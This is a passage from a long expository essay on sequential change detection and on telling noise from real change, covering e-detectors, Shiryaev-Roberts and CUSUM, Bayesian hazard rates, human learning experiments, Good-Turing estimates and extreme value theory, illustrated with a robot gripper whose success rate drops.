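Let x be 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one. Before each grasp, the robot chooses a number k between 0 and 10 and makes a bet that multiplies its stake by

L = 1 + k(0.9 − x).

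A failure multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.9k and a success multiplies it by 1 − 0.1k. The limit of 10 keeps the stake from going negative. If the success rate is 90%, L averages

0.1 × (1 + 0.9k) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1k) = 1,

so the bet is fair. The robot adds to its stake as the Shiryaev-Roberts bettor does, so its fortune M starts at zero and follows

Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × Lₙ,

and the robot gives an alarm when M reaches 1/a. For an ARL of 10,000, a is 0.0001.

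The proof that the ARL is at least 1/a makes the earlier argument for Shiryaev-Roberts precise, in three steps.

1. In an unchanged world, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of Mₙ is Mₙ₋₁ + 1. The difference Mₙ − n therefore has no tendency to rise or fall, which makes it a martingale.
2. Let T be the time of the alarm, and suppose the robot stops at T or at attempt m, whichever comes first. The optional stopping theorem states that no such rule for quitting can turn a fair game into a favourable one. The average fortune at the stopping time therefore equals the average number of attempts. As m grows, this gives E[M_T] ≤ E[T].
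3. At the alarm, M_T is at least 1/a. Hence E[T] ≥ E[M_T] ≥ 1/a. If the alarm might never come, the average time is infinite and the claim holds anyway.

The inequality in the second step defines an e-detector. It must hold for every stopping rule and for every distribution that the nominal model allows.

With k = 10/3, a failure multiplies the stake by 1 + 3 = 4 and a success multiplies it by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. These are the gripper's likelihood ratios for a drop to 60%, so the e-detector becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts detector for that change. A bet of size k corresponds to a new success rate of 0.9 − 0.09k. A bound from Shin and colleagues implies that, with k = 10/3, the worst-case average delay in detecting a drop to 60% is at most 39 attempts.

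The proof assumes nothing about the changed world. It only requires L to average at most 1, given the past, while nothing has changed. The nominal model therefore only has to assume that each grasp has at least a 90% chance of success given everything before it, rather than exactly 90% independently of the others. The chance may vary from one grasp to the next. x can also be any score between 0 and 1, not just a success or a failure, as long as its average, given the past, is at least 0.9. The robot doesn't need to know anything else about how the score varies.

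Shin and colleagues applied this approach to the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. The size of the points margins varied from season to season, which made it hard to justify any particular distribution. Their nominal model included only two assumptions: the team's average margin was −1 or worse, and no margin exceeded 80 points. They wanted to detect a rise in the average to above 1. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

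### Hedging over several possible changes

A badly chosen k still keeps false alarms under control but can make detection very slow, as in a mismatched CUSUM. The robot can hedge by running several bets at once and averaging their fortunes. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the threshold stays the same.

Suppose the robot divides its stake equally between bets on 85%, 80%, 70% and 60%, with k equal to 5/9, 10/9, 20/9 and 10/3. Each bet starts with a quarter of the stake, so it must grow by a factor four times as large to trigger the alarm alone. This requires 1.39 nats of evidence on top of the original 9.21, so by the first-order formula, the delay for each of the four changes is at most about 15% longer. Changes to rates between these four take only a little longer to detect. If the success rate falls to 75%, the bet on 70% still provides 93% of the evidence that the best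 possible bet would.

The robot can't use whichever bet is doing best, as the GLR does, because Shin and colleagues warn that taking the maximum over bets does not in general give a valid e-detector. But it may choose the next k from past outcomes, because the bet is still fair when the robot makes it. If the robot cannot specify the smallest change that matters, they recommend adding bets on smaller and smaller changes over time. The number of bets need only grow with the logarithm of the number of observations.

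To use these e-detectors, the robot must still specify in advance which distributions count as normal. In July 2026, Saha and Ramdas removed this requirement with what they call non-partitioned e-detectors. The robot specifies one broad family of distributions, such as all possible success rates, and checks whether any single member could explain the whole record. For each candidate rate, it runs a separate e-detector that treats that rate as the nominal model, and it raises an alarm only when the smallest fortune reaches the threshold. If nothing has changed, one candidate is the true rate. The smallest fortune cannot exceed that candidate's fortune, so the ARL guarantee carries over.

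If the change comes late enough, the delay is still about log ARL divided by the KL divergence, the same as if the robot had known both rates. In simulations where the mean of a normal distribution rose by one standard deviation after 500 observations, the average delay was 17.3 observations at a guaranteed ARL of 1,000. The theoretical benchmark was 13.8, and an earlier method based on confidence intervals took 28.5. The exact version rechecks every possible starting point at each update, so updates take longer as the record grows.

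An early change can be impossible to detect reliably this way. If the pad tears after five attempts, the record looks almost the same as if the gripper had always succeeded 60% of the time. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on the chance of ever detecting a change when the chance of ever giving a false alarm is kept below a fixed level. If that level is 1%, the limit for this tear is about 40%.

### Testing whether the order of the data matters

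Conformal test martingales assume even less about the distribution. They test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the record is equally probable. Independent grasps with a constant success rate are exchangeable, whatever the rate. If the rate drops halfway through, the grasps are no longer exchangeable, because failures are more likely in the second half of the record.

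*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes how the test works. It scores each new observation by how well it fits a prediction or some earlier data. It then ranks that score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random, and converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and spread evenly over the interval. The test bets against this, for example with the factor 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Combining the bets as in CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts gives a detector with a guaranteed ARL.

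The bettor sees only the ranks. This restriction is necessary because if the bettor sees all the data, no bet that is fair under every exchangeable distribution can ever make money (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

The choice of score strongly affects the delay. Vovk and colleagues trained prediction algorithms on white wines and then switched the incoming data to red wines. With the CUSUM version, the median delay was 29 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training example, 55 when it was a neural network's signed prediction error, and 721 when it was another algorithm's absolute error. In some runs the evidence stopped growing after a while, because enough red wines had entered the record to make them look normal. A robot that misses the first stretch after a change may therefore find the change harder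 to detect later.

Exchangeability is often the wrong assumption for an agent that acts, because its observations depend on its state and actions. The order of the data therefore matters even in an unchanged world. A gripper that takes the easy parts first will fail more often as the bin empties. A failed grasp may also wedge a part into a corner and make the next failure more likely. *Conformal testing* (2021) develops conformal tests to detect this kind of dependence between successive outcomes. Such a test can correctly reject exchangeability even though the pad is intact.

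An agent with a model of these dependencies can bet against the model's predictions instead. If the nominal model gives the next grasp a success probability pₜ in the current state, the factor 1 + k(pₜ − x) averages 1 as long as the model is right, regardless of how the agent reached that state. Saha and Ramdas also give a version for two-state data in which the probability of the next state depends on the current one. It estimates the transition probabilities from the record, so the agent does not need to know them.

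### No detector is fast against every change

Even a perfectly tuned detector is slow to find small changes. For a drop to 89%, the first-order formula gives a delay of about 17,000 attempts at an ARL of 10,000. The formula is inaccurate when the delay exceeds the ARL, but an alarm would still be very weak evidence of a change.

A detector can also miss a large change because it bets on the wrong feature of the data. Suppose a damaged gripper still succeeds 90% of the time, but now fails on exactly every tenth grasp. A bettor who knew the pattern and where it started would gain 0.325 nats per attempt, slightly more than if the success rate had dropped to 60%, and would need about 28 attempts to detect the change at an ARL of 10,000. The four bets on lower success rates would never trigger an alarm, because the success rate has not changed.

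The robot could add this pattern to its mixture, but every addition leaves less of the stake for the other bets. If it divided the stake equally over all 2³⁰ possible records of 30 grasps, each would get about a billionth. That division is the same as betting that the success rate has fallen to 50%, since a fair coin also makes every record equally likely. Over many grasps, that bet loses value unless the true success rate is below about 73%.

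## How does a Bayesian learner divide surprise between noise and change?

The detectors described so far raise an alarm when the evidence for a change reaches a threshold, but they don't give the probability that the world has changed. To calculate that, the robot also needs to know how often changes happen. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief about when the change will come and revises it after every observation. The simplest prior assumes a constant hazard rate ρ, meaning an intact pad has the same probability ρ of tearing before each grasp, however long it has lasted.

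### From three failures to a probability

Albert Shiryaev solved this version of the problem in the 1960s. Let p be the probability that the pad has already torn, given everything the robot has seen. At each grasp, the robot updates p in two steps.

1. Before the grasp, the robot allows for the chance that the pad has just torn. The probability rises from p to p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. After the grasp, the robot converts this probability to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is 4 for a failure and 2/3 for a success.

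If Λ stands for the odds p/(1 − p), the two steps combine into

Λₙ = (Λₙ₋₁ + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ).

The table follows a robot that is certain at the start that the pad is intact, and then sees three failures.

| Failures so far | Probability of a tear, hazard rate 1/1000 | Probability of a tear, hazard rate 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 29% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 64% |

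The same evidence leads to opposite decisions in the two columns. If a robot's rule is to stop work once a tear is more likely than not, it would stop with an assumed hazard rate of 1/50 but carry on with 1/1000. At the lower rate, it would stop only after two more failures in a row.

Like the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, the Bayesian odds add up the likelihood ratios for every possible change point. After three failures, the sum is 64 + 16 + 4 = 84, so with a hazard rate ρ of 1/1000, the odds of a tear are about 84 to 1,000. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the Bayesian odds divided by ρ approach the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic as ρ shrinks, so the Shiryaev-Roberts detector behaves like a Bayesian learner that expects changes to be extremely rare.

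The robot can't be certain that the pad is intact even after a long run of successes, because the pad may have torn a few grasps ago and a torn gripper still succeeds 60% of the time. During such a run, the odds of a tear settle at about twice the hazard rate. Three failures then raise the probability of a tear to 18% if the hazard rate is 1/1000, and to 82% if it is 1/50.

Suppose a false alarm is one that comes before the change. Shiryaev proved that, for a constant hazard rate, no rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay than giving the alarm when p reaches a fixed threshold. A threshold of 99% keeps this probability to at most 1%, because the pad is at most 1% likely to be intact when the alarm comes. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this threshold with a hazard rate of 1/100 and a mean that rose by one standard deviation. They found that 0.56% of the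 alarms were false and that the average delay was about 14 observations.

But the guarantee holds only if the assumed hazard rate is right. Suppose pads tear once in 1,000 grasps but the robot assumes once in 50. If a new pad fails on its first three grasps, the robot will put the probability of a tear at 64%, though only 8% of pads with that record are torn.

A high hazard rate can also outweigh the observations. In the limit of rare false alarms, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the average delay as

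log(1/α) / ( D(f₁‖f₀) + |log(1 − ρ)| ),

where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. With a hazard rate of 1/50, the second term in the denominator is 0.020. That is small next to the 0.311 nats per grasp from a drop to 60%, but larger than the 0.012 from a drop to 85%. For the smaller drop, the passage of time tells the robot more than the grasps do. It could meet a 1% limit on false alarms by stopping after 228 attempts without looking at any of them, since by then 99% of pads would have torn.

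### Where does a hazard rate come from?

Maintenance records are the obvious source. If a fleet of identical robots has torn 40 pads in 40,000 grasps, 1/1000 is a reasonable estimate. But a pad that wears out does not have a constant hazard rate. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, use a more general hazard function,

H(τ) = P(g = τ) / P(g ≥ τ),

where g is the number of steps from one change to the next. Suppose every pad tears somewhere between its 901st and its 1,100th grasp, with equal probability for each. The hazard rate is then zero for the first 900 grasps, 1/200 at the 901st, 1/100 at the 1,001st and 1 at the 1,100th. Three failures from a new pad would have to be noise, while the same failures from an old one would be good evidence of a tear.

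*BLAST* (2025), which adapts Adams and MacKay's method to images, recommends building such knowledge into the hazard function when it is available and using a constant otherwise. Someone still has to choose the constant, and Adams and MacKay set it in advance, at 1/250 for two of their data sets and 1/1000 for the third.

A learner can also estimate the hazard rate from experience. The model in *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* starts with a probability distribution over possible hazard rates, updates it as observations arrive, and allows the rate to change. When changes are rare, though, the learner has little data for this estimate. A thousand grasps without a tear are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any hazard rate from zero to about 3/1000. The robot also never sees a tear directly, so it has to estimate the rate from changes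 it only inferred.

A wrong hazard rate adds fairly little delay. Raising the rate from 1/1000 to 1/50 multiplies the odds by about 20, or 3.0 nats, and a torn gripper provides that much evidence in about ten grasps. The choice matters even less if the user sets the threshold by the average run length instead of the posterior probability. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated a rise of half a standard deviation in a mean, with every detector tuned to an average run length of 1,000. Shiryaev detectors with hazard rates of 1/1000 and 1/50 performed much like the Shiryaev-Roberts detector. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the others were faster when the change came later.

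### Tracking the time since the last change

Shiryaev's method assumes a single change to a known new success rate. In a real factory, a technician may replace the torn pad, the new pad may also tear, and the success rate may be different each time. Adams and MacKay deal with repeated changes by tracking the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The robot doesn't know the run length, so it assigns a probability to every possible value. For each value, it counts the successes and failures in that run. After each grasp, it updates the probabilities as follows.

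1. For every run length r, it calculates how probable the outcome was, given the counts for that run.
2. It multiplies this by the current probability of r and by 1 − H, and assigns the result to run length r + 1. This covers the case in which the run continues.
3. It repeats the multiplication with H in place of 1 − H, adds the results for all values of r, and assigns the total to run length zero. This covers the case in which a new run starts with the next grasp.
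4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and updates the counts.

Suppose the robot treats all success rates as equally likely at the start of a run. After 90 successes and 10 failures in the current run, it sees three more failures. If the old run is continuing, these failures had a probability of 11/102 × 12/103 × 13/104, or 0.0016. If a new run started just before them, they had a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 0.25, about 159 times as high. The ratio exceeds 64 because the robot now considers success rates far below 60%.

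With a hazard rate of 1/250, it is about 0.64 times as probable that a new run has begun as that the old one is continuing. The next grasp has an 87% chance of success if the old run is continuing and a 20% chance if a new one has begun. If these were the only two possibilities, the robot would weight each chance by the probability of its run and predict a 61% chance of success. It can therefore adjust its expectations without first deciding whether the failures were noise or a change.

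Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 measurements from a borehole. The points where the estimated run length fell to zero matched jumps in the data well, and the predictions became less certain just after each jump. They also analyzed three years of share prices and more than a century of coal-mining disasters. These examples show that the method works on different kinds of data, but Adams and MacKay did not measure how often it raises false alarms or how long it takes to detect a change. Each update takes more computation as the record gets longer, although discarding very improbable run lengths keeps the average roughly constant.

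### When the amount of noise is also unknown

The problem is harder when the learner must estimate both how noisy the outcomes are and how quickly the world changes. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, describe a learner tracking a quantity that drifts, such as the force a gripper needs to hold a part as its pad wears. At each step, the true value moves by a random amount with variance v, which they call volatility. The learner observes the true value plus a random error with variance s, which they call stochasticity.

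If the learner knows v and s, it can use the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate), with α = (w + v) / (w + v + s),

where w is the variance of the learner's uncertainty about the true value after the previous outcome. The number α is the learning rate. It is the share of each surprise that the learner attributes to the true value, and the rest counts as noise. Higher volatility raises the best learning rate and higher stochasticity lowers it.

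A Bayesian learner can separate noise from change by the correlation between successive outcomes. When the true value moves, later outcomes move with it, which raises the correlation. A random error affects only one outcome, so more noise lowers the correlation. The size of the learner's surprises isn't enough to separate the two, because both noise and change spread the outcomes more widely.

The jumps from one outcome to the next have a variance of v + 2s. The covariance between one jump and the next is −s, because when an error pushes one outcome up, the next outcome is usually lower. The jumps have the same variance in all three worlds below.

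| Volatility v | Stochasticity s | Variance of the jumps | Correlation between successive jumps | Best learning rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −0.33 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | −0.50 | 0 |

A learner that cannot represent one kind of variation will mistake it for the other. Suppose a learner assumes that s is always 1 and chooses v to match the variance of the jumps. In the world where the true value never moves, it would conclude that v is 4 and use a learning rate of 0.83, so it would move its estimate 83% of the way to each new observation. A learner that assumes the true value never moves would make the opposite mistake in the world where v is 4. It would attribute all the variation to noise and gradually stop learning.

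Piray and Daw's model avoids this by estimating volatility and stochasticity together. It keeps many guesses at the pair, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict the outcomes best. About a hundred guesses were enough in practice. In simulations, the model's learning rate rose as volatility increased and fell as stochasticity increased. When Piray and Daw stopped the model from estimating stochasticity, its learning rate rose as stochasticity increased. When they stopped it from estimating volatility, its learning rate fell as volatility increased.

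They argue that damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in learning from rewards and threats, has a similar effect in rats. After the relationship between a light, a tone and food changed, healthy rats learned faster, but rats with amygdala damage learned more slowly, as if they had taken the change for noise.

Success-or-failure outcomes carry less information, because their average also fixes their variance. A gripper with a constant 85% success rate has the same overall record as one that alternates between long, equal spells at 100% and 70%. Only the order of the outcomes differs. After a failure, the steady gripper fails again 15% of the time, and the alternating one 30%.

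### Experiments on people

In 2005 Cade Massey and George Wu gave people a task much like Shiryaev's problem. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls from a source that could switch once to a different mixture of colours. They knew both mixtures and the probability of a switch, and after each ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. Participants paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the hazard rate and the reliability of the evidence, so they tended to overreact when switches were rare and the evidence was weak, and to underreact when switches were common and the evidence was strong. Someone who always put the probability of a torn pad at 30% after three failures would overreact at a hazard rate of 1/1000, where the correct answer is 8%, and underreact at 1/50, where it is 64%.

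In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues studied volatility by having people choose repeatedly between two options. In a stable phase, the same option was correct on 75% of trials. In a volatile phase, the better option was correct on 80% of trials, but the options swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. Participants had higher learning rates in the volatile phase, as a Bayesian learner would. But Piray and Daw point out that experiments of this type did not vary stochasticity, and could not have varied it independently because the outcomes were binary.

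Other experiments used numbers instead. In one described in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, 30 people predicted the next number in a sequence between 0 and 300. The mean jumped with a hazard rate of 0.1, except just after a previous jump, and the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives a formula for the probability that the mean has just jumped:

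Ω = (h/300) / ( h/300 + (1 − h) × N(x) ).

Here h is the hazard rate, 1/300 is the probability density of any outcome after a jump, and N(x) is the density of the actual outcome if there was no jump. If a learner knew the old mean precisely and missed by 20 points, the probability of a jump would be 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and 93% with a standard deviation of 5. The learning rate rises towards 1 as this probability rises.

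In experiments of this kind, people's learning rates fell as noise increased, as the theory predicts. However, Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, argue that the task made change too easy to tell from noise. The average jump was about 100 points, while the noise had a standard deviation of only 5 or 10.

Pulcu and Browning designed a task in which noise and change produced outcomes of similar size. Seventy people chose between two shapes that brought wins and losses of up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amount switched between a low and a high range every 9 to 15 trials, and in stable blocks it stayed constant. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 35 pence. Participants' learning rates rose with volatility, but noise had no consistent effect. In stable blocks, more noise even raised the learning rate. A Bayesian model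 that saw the same outcomes adjusted correctly to both, so the outcomes contained enough information to tell noise from change.

*The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* also found no general fall in learning rates when noise increased. In one of its two experiments, more anxious participants were more likely to switch after a loss when noise was high, but only if volatility was low.

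Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, obtained a different result with a much larger sample. They had 2,532 people move a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created volatility and the wind created stochasticity, and the two varied independently over four blocks. On average, learning rates rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity. The pattern was the same among 723 people who completed two tasks with binary outcomes.

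Differences in instructions and measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Fang and Piray told participants that the bird and the wind were separate causes. Pulcu and Browning told participants that the best option might change, but did not mention the different kinds of uncertainty. The bucket showed directly how far each participant's estimate had moved, while Pulcu and Browning had to infer learning rates from choices. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

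Fang and Piray also found large differences between people that their averages do not show. They classified 526 participants as responding clearly and correctly to both stochasticity and volatility. Another 349 mistook noise for change, raising their learning rates when stochasticity increased, and 315 mistook change for noise, lowering theirs when volatility increased. About half of the participants fit none of these groups. Those who mistook noise for change scored higher on anxiety and depression than those who mistook change for noise, who scored higher on gambling and other compulsive behaviour. Across the whole sample, though, sensitivity to stochasticity was not associated with either set of symptoms.

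Methamphetamine can also alter how well some people cope with noise. Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, gave 94 adults a task in which the chance of winning with each symbol changed every 30 to 35 trials. Among people who had done poorly in an earlier session, the drug raised the share of correct choices from 69% to 74% in the later trials after a change. It made no difference to people who had done well. Their modelling suggests that the drug reduced the influence of misleading outcomes when rewards were less predictable.

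### Objections to the Bayesian account

A critic could say that these models explain too much, because some set of prior beliefs will justify almost any behaviour. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) attributes some human biases to correct reasoning from wrong assumptions, and others to shortcuts that save mental effort. With both explanations available, few mistakes would count against the theory.

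Pulcu and Browning reproduced their participants' behaviour by giving an ideal Bayesian model a coarser representation of noise and volatility, which made it mistake noise for volatility. They chose the degree of coarseness to match each participant's choices, so they acknowledge that a good fit to learning rates proves little. As a separate check, they measured the participants' pupils, which tend to widen as people revise their beliefs. The coarse model's noise estimates explained some variation in pupil size that the ideal model's did not, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.04).

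Fang and Piray have a better reply. Before they collected their data, the theory already predicted that more noise would raise the learning rate of a learner that can't represent stochasticity, rather than leave it unchanged. They also set the cut-offs for their groups using an earlier sample of 643 people. Measurement error could still have put some participants in the wrong group, since each person completed only four blocks. The groups also differed in symptoms, which makes it less likely that they reflect error alone, but those differences were modest.

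Simple approximations may answer another objection, that people could not carry out such long calculations. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules* replaces the full set of run lengths with a few learners, each with a fixed learning rate, and combines their predictions. It reported that a small number of these learners gave the best account of human behaviour. *Correction* (Wilson, Nassar and colleagues, 2018) later reported an error that changed some of the results, so the exact comparisons in the original paper are unreliable.

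The models also assume a particular form of change. Piray and Daw's learner expects gradual drift, yet many of the experiments they discuss used sudden reversals. They argue that learners built for either kind of change reduce to similar rules, with a learning rate that rises when the world seems to have changed. They expect their conclusions to hold for sudden changes too, and their simulations of reversal tasks support this. This argument is weaker for a robot that must identify when a tear occurred, because a model of gradual drift does not estimate a change point. It also doesn't help a learner whose hypotheses are all false, since the probabilities it assigns to noise and change will still add up to 100%.

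## How can an agent tell a rare event, a model that was always wrong and a changed world apart?

Most of the detectors described so far test the nominal model, so they can give an alarm when the model was wrong from the start as well as when the world has changed. The gripper's 90% success rate is an estimate from a limited record. A gripper whose true rate is 85% has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least 90 times in its first 100 grasps. Suppose the robot then adopts 90% as its nominal rate and runs a CUSUM built for a drop to 60%, with a threshold of 9.21. It will get a false alarm about every 2,900 attempts instead of the expected 90,000, even though the pad is intact throughout.

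### Outcomes the agent has never seen

An agent can learn least from its record about outcomes that are missing from it. Suppose the gripper has made 300 grasps and has never dropped a part after lifting it. If each grasp has a probability p of ending in a drop, the chance of 300 grasps without one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at the usual 95% level, the robot can rule out only drop rates above about 1%. In general, the upper limit on an event's probability after n trials without it is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

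A drop on attempt 301 may therefore be a rare event in an unchanged world. Robot tests have the same limit. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in 100-episode exams and failed any skill that caused a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing such an exam. The paper then tested four skills near the pass mark for 300 more episodes each. All four succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%.

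*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that very rare events need far longer records. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when later decisions rely on them, and recommends a prior based on everything known about the event. If the gripper's maker knows that drops happen once in 100,000 grasps, a robot that assumes a 1% drop rate will treat the first few drops as ordinary and take longer to notice a new fault.

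### How often should something new happen?

In a richer environment, there may be many kinds of outcome that the agent has not yet seen. Suppose a robot has recorded 500 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and 20 of them were of kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next transition will be of an unseen kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations) = 20/500 = 4%.

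I. J. Good published this formula in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj explain it in *Just Wing It* (2024) by leaving out one observation at a time. If the robot removes one transition from its record, the remaining 499 will contain another of the same kind unless that kind occurred only once. If the robot treats each of the 500 transitions in turn as the next one, 20 will be new, because 20 kinds occurred only once.

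A model that copies past frequencies gives a probability of zero to any kind of event it has not seen. When one occurs, the likelihood ratio is infinite, so no threshold can prevent an alarm. In this example, the robot would report a change about once every 25 transitions, even though nothing had changed.

The robot can instead reserve 4% of the probability for all unseen kinds together and scale down the rest. Suppose that after a change, 30% of transitions would be of unseen kinds. Each new kind then adds log(0.30/0.04), or 2.0 nats, to the evidence for a change, and each familiar one subtracts log(0.96/0.70), or 0.3 nats. One new kind no longer triggers an alarm at a threshold of 9.21, but five in a row do. At a rate of 4%, the robot should expect about four new kinds in the next 100 transitions, and the probability of 15 or more is about 1 in 90,000. Even if the true rate were 6%, that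 probability would be about 1 in 1,000.

In an unchanged world, the probability of meeting something new can only fall as the record grows, because each new kind becomes familiar. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use this fact to decide when developers have tested an AI agent for long enough. Standard Good-Turing limits on this probability hold for a sample size chosen in advance. The paper's limit, which is built from bets like an e-detector, remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test.

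Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. At first, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that this figure had fallen below 10%. They acknowledge that their limit doesn't account for how much harm an unseen failure would do. The limit could also serve as a nominal rate after release. If new kinds of failure then kept appearing in 20% of sessions, the agent or its tasks would probably have changed.

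### How extreme should a reading be?

Counting kinds doesn't work for measurements such as speed or force, because almost every reading is new, so an agent has to judge how far a reading lies beyond the usual range. Extreme value theory helps because it describes the largest values in a sample without fully describing the ordinary ones. Under the Fisher-Tippett theorem, its central result, if the distribution of the maximum of many independent readings settles to a fixed shape after suitable rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. One of these is a reversed form of the Weibull distribution.

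Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, built an agent on this idea. It balances a pole on a cart in a three-dimensional arena where balls fly around and may hit the cart. The agent computes 64 measures of dissimilarity: 34 describe starting positions, 9 describe velocities, and 21 compare its predictions with what happened. The team ran 3,000 normal trials and fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each measure. The fitted distribution gives the threshold that an extreme value exceeds with probability 1 − p:

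δ = μ + σ × (−log(1 − p))^(1/ξ),

where μ, σ and ξ set its location, scale and shape.

At each step, the agent adds up the probabilities from its 64 Weibull models to get a score. A single score was too noisy to use because a trial contained 200 episodes of up to 200 steps. The agent therefore uses KL divergence to compare the distribution of scores in each episode with the distribution in normal episodes, and accumulates the result over episodes.

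One team designed the changes and ran the tests, and the team that built the agent did not know what the changes would be. Each of the 360 trials had 20 to 40 normal episodes before the change. A second version of the agent used Gaussian (normal) distributions and ignored any reading within three standard deviations of the mean. The table shows the results for changes to the balls, such as their size or number, and to how they moved.

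| Model of the measures | What changed | Trials with a false alarm | Trials with a correct detection | Average delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Balls | 0% | 100% | 3.8 |
| Weibull | Their movement | 0% | 100% | 8.6 |
| Gaussian | Balls | 28% | 72% | 2.7 |
| Gaussian | Their movement | 23% | 77% | 4.9 |

Boult, Windesheim and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the data. Some measures had much thicker tails than a Gaussian, so normal readings often fell more than three standard deviations from the mean. Others had firm limits, since a ball cannot pass through a wall. But the Gaussian version never missed a change; its only errors were early alarms, and it was faster when it succeeded. A higher threshold might have removed many of its false alarms while adding some delay, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the Weibull fits.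 The Weibull version had a perfect record, but by the rule of three, no false alarms in 360 trials is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.8% per trial.

The Weibull agent detected only 3% of changes to relations between objects and 1% of changes to interactions. Despite these low rates, the paper's abstract mentions detecting "many" changes that, like these, had little effect on balancing. The team suspects that the agent missed the changes to interactions because it pooled the readings from all the balls, so none of its 64 measures described how one ball affected another.

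### Bursts of failures

Many detectors also assume that successive outcomes are independent. Suppose a failed grasp often wedges the part into a corner, so the next grasp fails half the time. After a success, the next grasp fails only one time in 18. The overall success rate is still 90%, but the probability that three given consecutive attempts all fail is 2.5% instead of 0.1%. A CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 that assumes independence would give a false alarm about every 650 attempts instead of every 90,000.

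The robot could restore the original false alarm rate by raising the threshold to about 25, but detecting a drop to 60% would then take about 80 attempts instead of 29. Including the dependence in the nominal model would work better. A second failure in a row would then have a nominal probability of 50%, so it would be weak evidence of a torn pad at best.

Dependence between grasps also reduces how much the robot can learn from its record. With these bursts, 1,000 grasps provide about as much information about the long-run success rate as 385 independent ones.

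The Good-Turing estimate can also be wrong when nearby observations are correlated. A robot that notes which room it is in once a second, and usually stays in each for a couple of minutes, might cover only ten rooms in a thousand notes. Almost no room appears exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero, even if the building has hundreds of rooms that the robot has never entered. Pananjady and colleagues prove that this error need not shrink as the record grows. Their solution is to leave out a window of observations around each one and check whether the same room appears outside the window. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting room affects where the robot is likely to be. The expected squared error is then at most about the mixing time divided by the length of the record, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

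### Confidence in a false hypothesis

A Bayesian learner weighs several hypotheses instead of relying on one, but it compares only the hypotheses on its list. Suppose the robot believes that its success rate is either 90%, with an intact pad, or 60%, with a torn one. If the rate has been 85% from the start, each grasp favours 90% over 60% by 0.137 nats on average. After 100 grasps, the odds in favour of 90% will typically be nearly a million to one, although both hypotheses are false. If the pad is intact but the rate has been 70% from the start because the parts are oily, the robot will become almost certain that the pad has torn.

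Robert Berk first studied this behaviour in 1966, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the approximate form

posterior weight of θ ∝ prior weight of θ × exp( −n × (d(θ) − d*) ),

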